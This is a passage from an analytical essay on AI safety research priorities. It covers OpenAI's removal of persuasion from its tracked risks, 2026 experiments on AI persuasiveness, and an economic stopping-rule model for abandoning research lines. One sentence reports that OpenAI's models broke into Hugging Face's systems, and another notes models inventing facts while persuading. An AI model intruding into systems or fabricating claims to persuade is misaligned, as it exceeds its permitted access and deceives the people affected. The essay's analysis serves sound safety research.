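Two people can give the same low estimate of a risk and need different evidence to change their minds. Suppose both put the chance of severe harm from AI persuasion at 2%, counting only harm from AI that is more persuasive than experts. One thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will become that persuasive and a 40% chance that severe harm would follow if it did. The other puts those chances at 80% and 2.5%. If an experiment then establishes that AI is more persuasive than experts, the first person's estimate rises from 2% to 40%, and the second's rises to only 2.5%.

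A closure should therefore be judged against the reason given for it. OpenAI's stated reason for dropping persuasion was about the kind of harm, which makes it more like the second person. The 2026 experiments are only weak evidence that this closure was false, because they provide very little evidence about whether a change of opinion could lead to thousands of deaths. They would be close to a refutation if OpenAI had dropped persuasion because its models weren't good enough at it.

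The experiments bear on some of the other criteria. They show that persuasion is measurable, in that researchers can rank models and people on a common scale, although nobody has shown that the ranking tracks the potential for severe harm. They are also fairly direct evidence that the risk is "net new", because debaters and canvassers were among the best means of persuasion available in 2021, and the AI beat them. It must also have been much cheaper, since a ten-minute conversation with a canvasser cost about £23 in wages at the £140 an hour that the study paid. If OpenAI's real reason for removing persuasion was that AI added nothing to what human campaigners could already do, it should reconsider.

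The follow-up gives some support to OpenAI's view that the harm can be remedied, because an opinion that fades within a year leaves time to correct it. But a vote or a bank withdrawal has consequences that don't fade along with the opinion that caused it. An AI can also repeat the conversation. Nobody in the study had repeated conversations on one subject over several months, so the 1.9 points may understate the effect of a sustained campaign.

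The results also raise doubts about the measures that replaced the tracking, whichever criterion persuasion failed. Provenance measures let people know that a machine produced something, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive. Monitoring after release may catch an organised influence operation, but it is less suited to catching a model that makes up facts when a user asks it to argue for something harmless, such as a donation. Some models in the study made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, and others made far less accurate ones. A developer could find that out before release and improve the model with more training, so a pre-release test of persuasion could change a decision. The test would measure accuracy under instructions to persuade, and would cost less than recruiting world champions.

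OpenAI's decision to stop testing each model against a catastrophic threshold is therefore defensible on the evidence so far. But leaving persuasion off the research list looks like a mistake, and already did before the experiments.

### What should reopen the decision

OpenAI hasn't named a result that would return persuasion to its list of tracked risks. It says only that it reviews the list periodically or when it learns significant new information. But if it removed persuasion because the potential harm wasn't severe enough, another study showing that AI persuades better than human experts shouldn't be enough to restore it. The missing evidence is about what large numbers of people do after talking to an AI in ordinary life about a decision that could kill or ruin them if they get it wrong.

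Researchers could test whether an AI can talk people into getting a vaccine, though they can't ethically test whether it can talk people out of one. A health service might offer conversations with an AI to a random half of the patients who haven't had a recommended vaccination, without paying them to take part, and then compare the two halves' vaccination rates. If the offer raised vaccination by several percentage points, a hostile campaign could plausibly lower it by a similar amount, and researchers could estimate the resulting deaths. If hardly anyone replied to the AI, that would be good evidence for OpenAI's position. The trial would also be worth running for its own sake.

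OpenAI should also reconsider the decision if the replacement measures fail. For example, if an influence operation used its models for months and reached millions of people before the company's investigators noticed, monitoring would no longer be a good reason to skip the test.

OpenAI could reconsider while it revises the framework for other reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is about monitoring, alignment and security during training, and doesn't mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to classify a new model's cyber capabilities and linked to the April 2025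 version. No replacement seems to have appeared since.

However, the Model Spec, one of the measures that replaced tracking, has changed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported at the end of October that OpenAI had reorganised it around five values. Two of them, honesty and human agency, bear on manipulation, since models are supposed to be open about what they don't know and help users make their own decisions. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully follow the new document.

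## Why researchers with different estimates stop at different points

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion within five months of each other, on much the same public evidence. Often neither side in a disagreement like this has misread the evidence. In a simple model with four numbers, two careful researchers can watch the same experiments fail, update their beliefs correctly, and still stop years apart.

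### A rule for stopping

Suppose a team thinks there is a probability *p* that its line of research can work. If it can, success comes at a rate of *r* a year, so the chance of success in any short period is *r* times the length of the period. If it can't, success never comes. A success is worth *V* and ends the line. The team's best alternative is worth *w* a year.

The line produces expected value at a rate of *p* × *r* × *V* a year, so the team should continue while

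p r V > w

and stop when *p* falls to the threshold *w*/(*rV*).

The probability falls because the team keeps failing. A workable line goes *t* years without a success with probability e^(−*rt*), and an unworkable one always does. By Bayes' rule, *t* years of failure therefore multiply the odds that the line can work by e^(−*rt*). The team stops when its odds have fallen to the threshold odds, which are *w*/(*rV* − *w*). That happens at time

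T = (1/r) ln(starting odds / threshold odds)

Take the invented values *r* = 0.5, *V* = 10 and *w* = 1, so a success is worth ten years of the alternative work. The threshold is then 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An optimist who starts at 50% stops after 2.8 years, and a sceptic who starts at 30% stops after 1.1 years.

The optimist and the sceptic both stop when they give the line a 20% chance of being workable. But a workable line is much more likely to succeed before the optimist stops (75%) than before the sceptic does (42%).

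The economists Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) derive the same formula for work that comes in separate periods in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*. In *Contests for Experimentation*, they present a continuous version that allows for several people working on one problem at once. The belief at which everyone should stop doesn't depend on the number of people, but a larger group reaches it sooner. Two teams with the optimist's estimates would stop after 1.4 years if they share their results and make independent attempts.

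### When looking one step ahead is enough

The rule can compare the next moment's work with the next moment's alternative, without looking further ahead, because the only possible news is a success, and a success ends the line. Until then, the team's confidence in the line can only fall, so if the line isn't worth another week now, it won't be worth one later. Learning more about the line has no value to the team beyond the chance of the success itself, because after a success there is no decision left to improve.

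Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) point out that a team's patience doesn't affect when it should stop. The team would spend the next week on either the current line of research or the alternative, so discounting the future reduces the value of both equally.

The rule can fail if one success leads to more. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) study a choice between a safe option and a risky one that pays repeatedly if it is good and never pays otherwise. (The bandits are slot machines, the usual illustration of such a choice.) They prove that it can be best to keep trying the risky option even when the estimated chance that it is good is well below the level at which its immediate expected payoff would equal the safe option's.

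With the same illustrative numbers, suppose a workable method produces a success worth 10 every two years on average, for as long as anyone uses it, and the team discounts the future at 10% a year. The best threshold then falls from 20% to 4%, and the optimist should continue for 6.4 years.

The simple rule gives the same answer if *V* includes everything that the first success leads to. A method known to work produces 5 a year, 4 more than the alternative. At a 10% discount rate, that extra 4 a year is worth 40, so *V* is 50 and the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%. Patience matters again, because most of the value comes later. A team hoping for a new foundation for AI, as MIRI was, will therefore stop much too early if it counts only the first result as success.

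The rule also fails when evidence arrives gradually and can be good or bad. Kwon and Lippman model a firm that watches a pilot project's noisy profits, so its confidence in the project can recover after a bad month. The firm may be right to continue with a project that looks slightly unprofitable, because the next results may be better and it can still quit if they aren't. When the evidence is fairly precise, adding a little noise makes the firm take longer to decide, on average. When the evidence is already very noisy, more noise can lengthen or shorten that time, because the firm learns more slowly but also gains less by waiting.

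Most research lines are somewhere between the two. MIRI's researchers had weekly impressions of progress, and Redwood's team had attack times that turned out to mean little. The single-success model is a reasonable approximation if intermediate results are so unreliable that a sensible team would mostly ignore them.

### How the estimates change the stopping point

The stopping times under different estimates are as follows.

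| Estimates | Threshold | Optimist (starts at 50%) | Sceptic (starts at 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *r* = 0.5, *V* = 10, *w* = 1 | 20% | 2.8 years | 1.1 years |
| *V* doubles | 10% | 4.4 years | 2.7 years |
| *V* and *w* both double | 20% | 2.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Only *w* doubles | 40% | 0.8 years | Does not start |
| Only *r* doubles | 10% | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |

*V* depends on how likely the threat is, because protection is worth something only if the threat occurs. A researcher who now thinks the threat is twice as likely should double *V*. With *V* doubled, the optimist would continue for 4.4 years.

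But people who raise their estimate of one AI threat often raise their estimates of the others too. If the alternative is work on another threat that now also seems twice as likely, *w* doubles as well and the stopping point stays the same. General pessimism about AI is therefore no reason to persist with a particular line longer than a mildly worried researcher would. The stopping point depends on how much of the total risk comes from the threat this line addresses, compared with the threat the alternative addresses.

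Two people can also agree about when to stop for different reasons. A sceptic who thinks *V* is 20 stops after 2.7 years, almost the same time as an optimist who thinks *V* is 10. They might work together for two years without noticing they disagree. If a new study then convinced them both that *V* was 10, the sceptic would realise that their own stopping point had passed a year earlier, and the optimist would carry on.

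The success rate *r* affects the stopping point in two opposing ways. A faster team gets more from each year of work, which is a reason to continue for longer. But its failures are also stronger evidence that the line is unworkable, since a workable one would probably have succeeded by now, and this is a reason to stop sooner. Halac and colleagues show that the stopping time can therefore rise and then fall as ability increases. In the table, doubling *r* makes the optimist stop earlier and the sceptic stop later. A very good team that gives up quickly may have learned more than another team would from a much longer attempt.

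Researchers with identical estimates can also stop at different times. Cripps and colleagues consider several people who must each give something up to experiment but can all see the results, so each would prefer that somebody else do the work. In the simplest equilibrium for two people, where neither wants to change their plan, one stops and watches while the other continues. Later, when both are more pessimistic, they swap places, and eventually both give up. Together they experiment no more than one person would have alone, which is too little because each ignores what the results are worth to the other.

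Cripps and colleagues give the example of academics who share a research agenda. The effect should be weaker in AI safety if people care about the result rather than who gets it. But a small group that expects a large laboratory to run the next experiment has the same reason to wait, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that the group had stopped believing in the idea.

### Deadlines and delay

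Soares's case for stopping MIRI's 2017 research was that progress was too slow for the time available. In the model, slow progress means a low *r*, and the deadline affects *V* because a success is worth much less if it comes too late to use.

Suppose that a success needs five more years of engineering before anyone can use it, and that the deadline (the arrival of an AI system that makes the work irrelevant) arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, or roughly a 10% chance each year. The chance that it doesn't arrive within five years is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so *V* falls from 10 to about 6.1. The threshold rises to 33%, so the optimist stops after 1.4 years instead of 2.8, and the sceptic shouldn't start. At a rate of 0.3 a year, *V* falls to 2.2 and the threshold rises to 90%, so the optimist shouldn't start either.

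The optimist would begin the work only if they estimated the rate at less than about 18% a year, and the sceptic only if they estimated it at less than about 8%. Two researchers could easily have estimates on opposite sides of either threshold without holding unusual views about AI.

Here, the line loses value relative to the alternative because of the five-year delay after the success. The years spent searching don't count against the line, because the deadline is just as likely to cut short the alternative. If the alternative also takes five years to become useful, the deadline reduces *V* and *w* in the same proportion and cancels out. An argument from short timelines is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how soon the alternative would become useful. It is strong when the alternative is a filter that a company could install next month, and much weaker when it is another long research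 programme.

The result is different if people know roughly when the deadline will come. With exactly seven years left and a five-year delay, any success after year two would come too late to be useful, so the optimist would stop then. The deadline wouldn't affect the sceptic, who would already have stopped after 1.1 years.

### Who should pay for a test

Different estimates also lead people to disagree about whether to run another test. In the worked example near the start, the test costs 1 and is worth 2.05 to a team that thinks its line of research has a 0.1 probability of mattering.

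At a starting probability of 30%, the same test is worth nothing. Even a negative result would leave the probability at 8.7%, above the 4.8% threshold, so the team would continue either way. At 1%, the team would close the line without a test. A positive result would raise the probability to 7.5% and keep the line open, but it is so unlikely that the test is worth only 0.3, less than it costs. The test is worth running only for researchers whose starting probability is between about 1.9% and 14.3%.

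A believer at 30% and a doubter at 1% would therefore both decide against running the test, although the believer would continue the line of research and the doubter would end it. On these numbers both decisions about the test are reasonable, even if each researcher might accuse the other of being afraid of the result.

A funder who isn't sure which of them to trust may be right to pay. If the funder gives the doubter's estimate twice the weight of the believer's, the combined probability is about 10.7%, and the test is worth about 1.9. Whether it would end the argument depends on the result. After a positive result, both would want to continue. After a negative one, the believer would still want to continue and the doubter would still want to close the line, and the funder would have to decide between them. (The funder, now at about 2.6%, should close it.)

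### What researchers say would make them stop

Few researchers publish even rough values for *V* or *w*, but some have said what would make them stop. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team that cut back its research on sparse autoencoders says it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It also gives extra weight to scenarios where AGI arrives in two to five years, because it thinks those are the most important to influence.

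The team would want results within ten years even if it knew AGI was 20 years away. It argues that long-term progress usually breaks into shorter steps, and that people make faster progress when they get regular feedback. This is a claim about *r*, and someone with long timelines could accept it. The team admits that some of its urgency won't make sense to someone confident that AGI is far off.

A ten-year limit with a five-year delay after success leaves five years for searching. This has no effect on the optimist, who would stop sooner anyway, but it has a large effect on slow lines with a very big payoff. If *r* is 0.2 and *V* is 50, someone starting at 50% should search for 11 years without the limit, but only five with it. A long-term theoretical programme is likely to fit this description, so its supporters and the DeepMind team could agree about its chances and still disagree about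 when to end it.

In 2019, someone asked Buck Shlegeris, later of Redwood Research, what would persuade him that further AI safety work was worth little compared with other things. He could imagine several situations that would. There might be a plan that needed no further work and could align even a superintelligent system. AI systems might become better than people at the research. Enough of it might get done without people like him, perhaps because alignment turned out to be easy, or because companies had to solve the same problems to make their products work. Another technology might transform the world first, or another cause might turn out to be more important.

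Almost all of these are changes in *V* or *w*. A failed method isn't on the list, which makes sense because he was talking about the whole field, and if one method failed he would just try another. A researcher working on a single line of research should expect to leave it long before any of his conditions is met.

He doubted that he could convince himself that alignment was solved, just as he would struggle to convince himself that an operating system is secure. But he would accept the agreement of enough people he respected, and said that Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei would be sufficient. Other people can check that condition, but it is far from being met, given how pessimistic Yudkowsky and Soares have become.

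Shlegeris also said he probably wouldn't be working on AI safety if he thought AGI had less than a 30% chance of arriving within 50 years. He expected the world to change radically within a century and wanted to work on whichever change would matter first, which might be something like emulating human brains on computers. This surprised a reader who put the chance of AGI only a little above 30% and expected other technologies to advance slowly without AI. The reader saw fewer rival dangers to work on, so had a lower *w* and could sensibly stay in the field at a probability that would make Shlegeris leave.

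Shlegeris would have left if AGI seemed too far away, and Soares stopped a project partly because AGI seemed too close. These views are compatible. Suppose a result takes five years to become useful, and something else will transform the world in 50 years. The result then helps only if AGI arrives between those dates. A 30% chance of AGI within 50 years is a constant rate of about 0.7% a year, which gives a 26% chance that it arrives in that window. The chance is 70% at a rate of 5% a year, but only 22% at 30% a year. Slow research is therefore most valuable to people with middling timelines, while people with very long or very short timelines have reason to do something else, for opposite reasons.

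### Whether AI has made continuing cheaper

AI systems that can do research change these calculations, but not always in favour of continuing. If they double the speed of the current line but not the alternative, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. If they double the speed of both, *r* and *w* both double and the threshold stays at 20%, but the optimist stops after 1.4 years, having done the same amount of work in half the time. If they double only the alternative's speed, the threshold rises to 40% and the sceptic should leave at once.

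The DeepMind team's experience is closest to the last of these. In December 2025 it counted among the field's successes that researchers had made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. That should make the old work require less effort. But the team also changed direction partly because of AI progress, since more capable models had made new questions answerable. It thought a researcher could have a big impact much more easily by studying models that reason at length than by studying sparse autoencoders. For this team, the alternatives seem to have improved more than the work it was leaving.

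Theory may be different if a system like the OpenAI model that disproved a geometry conjecture can also find proofs about debate or agent foundations. However, that conjecture had already been stated. Much of the difficulty in work like MIRI's is deciding what to prove, and a single result in another field is little evidence about whether AI can do that.

AI will probably help least with work that has to wait for people. Faster analysis would hardly shorten an eight-week laboratory trial, or the months it takes to see whether a change of opinion lasts. If AI speeds up theory and programming but not these trials, the opportunity cost of the trials will rise even though their price hasn't changed.

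The prospect of faster research can also be a reason to wait. The simple rule ignores this because it assumes that *r* and *w* stay the same. Suppose that research on one line will become twice as fast in two years, the deadline arrives at a rate of 10% a year, and a success is useful immediately. For the optimist, the expected gain from starting now is worth about 1.9 years of the alternative work. Doing the alternative for two years first raises the expected gain to about 2.2, so waiting is better even though the line already beats the alternative.

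If the alternative will also become twice as fast, starting now is better, by 1.5 to 1.3. Waiting makes sense only if the line will benefit more from AI progress than other work will. Waiting also makes less sense as the deadline gets closer. If the deadline arrives at a rate of 30% a year, starting now is better even if only this line will get faster.

The DeepMind team similarly recommends, in most cases, leaving a problem until models are more capable when the best tasks available on today's models are extremely limited. That seems sensible if better models will make the problem easier to study and enough time will remain to use the answer. The prospect of better models is a poor reason to delay work that researchers could do just as well now.

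### The objection that the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows *p*, *r*, *V* or *w* for a real line of safety research, so stopping times calculated from guesses at them are rough estimates that can look more precise than they are. Halving *V* moves the optimist's stopping time from 2.8 years to 0.8, and doubling *V* moves it to 4.4.

In some fields, researchers can base their estimates on the records of many similar projects rather than guess. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025), for example, presents an empirical model of experimentation in standards development. AI safety has too few completed lines of research to build such a model.

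Stopping at the wrong time does less harm than one might expect, though, because the line and the alternative are worth about the same near the threshold. The next table shows the optimist's expected gain over doing only the alternative if the original estimates are correct, measured in years of the alternative work.

| Stops after | Expected gain |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 years | 0.93 |
| 1.4 years | 1.31 |
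| 2.8 years | 1.61 |
| 4.4 years | 1.36 |
| 8 years | −0.07 |

Someone who thought *V* was 20 when it was really 10 would stop at 4.4 years and lose the equivalent of about three months' work. Someone who thought it was 5 would stop at 0.8 years and lose about eight months' worth. Both errors are tolerable, but someone who carried on for eight years, as they might without making any estimate, would lose the whole gain.

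The formula can also be used to find how large *V* must be to justify continuing. After five years of failure, someone who began with the optimist's estimates should give the line a 7.6% chance of being workable. To justify another year, they would have to believe that *V* is more than 26, meaning a success would be worth more than 26 years of their next-best work. People who can't estimate *V* may still be able to judge whether 26 is absurdly high.

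A team in this position is likely to reply that the work was harder than it expected and that five years wasn't a fair trial. It may be right, since failure is evidence about difficulty as well as about the method, as in Wu's model. But the team then has to assume slow progress when it estimates the value of next year's work too. If it lowers *r* from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance that the line is workable rises from 7.6% to 38%, yet *V* still has to be more than 26, because success would take so much longer. A smaller revision, to 0.25, would lower the required *V* to 18.

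### Paid programmes and their funders

One argument for continuing AI safety research under uncertainty is that a research programme is much easier to stop than to start. When a writer made this argument online, a reader replied that the opposite is often true, because it can be very hard to stop work that people are being paid to do, especially if only those people know enough to judge whether it is worthwhile.

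The losses from ending a line of research justify only a short extension. Suppose that winding up the line loses the team half a year of the alternative work, whenever and however the line ends, and that the team discounts the future at 10% a year. Continuing postpones this loss but doesn't avoid it, so the threshold falls only from 20% to 19%, and the optimist should continue for about seven more weeks.

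The difference between a researcher's own alternatives and their funder's is probably more important. A specialist who would be half as productive in another field has a *w* of 0.5, so an optimist in that position should continue for 4.4 years. The funder could hire someone who already works in the other field, so its *w* is still 1 and it should want to stop after 2.8 years. They will disagree about whether to continue for more than a year and a half, even if both are honest and agree about the evidence and the threat. Money for retraining would narrow the gap.

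Economists who study research funding often find that projects end too early. In *The Financing of Innovation* (2005), Bergemann and Hege conclude that this happens to uncertain projects whether or not the funder can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. Halac and colleagues (2016) find that projects run by less able researchers can end too soon if the funder can observe neither ability nor effort. An able researcher could accept the contract meant for a less able one and earn more than the funder needed to pay, so the funder shortens that contract to make it less attractive.

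In these models, the funder decides when to stop funding and wants to keep as much of the value as it can. A charity funding AI safety may worry less about overpaying an able researcher, and it often relies on the researchers themselves to say whether their work is going well. Programmes are likely to run too long when researchers judge their own work, and to end too early when a distant funder judges it and trusts nobody. Both errors are possible in AI safety, and a programme's age does not show which has occurred.

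When an exploratory project reaches its time limit, the DeepMind team recommends that the researchers ideally discuss it with someone outside the project. A funder could do this for a whole line of research, and could prepare by asking for estimates of *p* and *r* before the work starts, when the researchers have no failures to explain. If they said that a workable method would probably succeed within two years, and the line hasn't succeeded after four, the funder can ask which estimate they now want to change and how that affects the case for funding another year.
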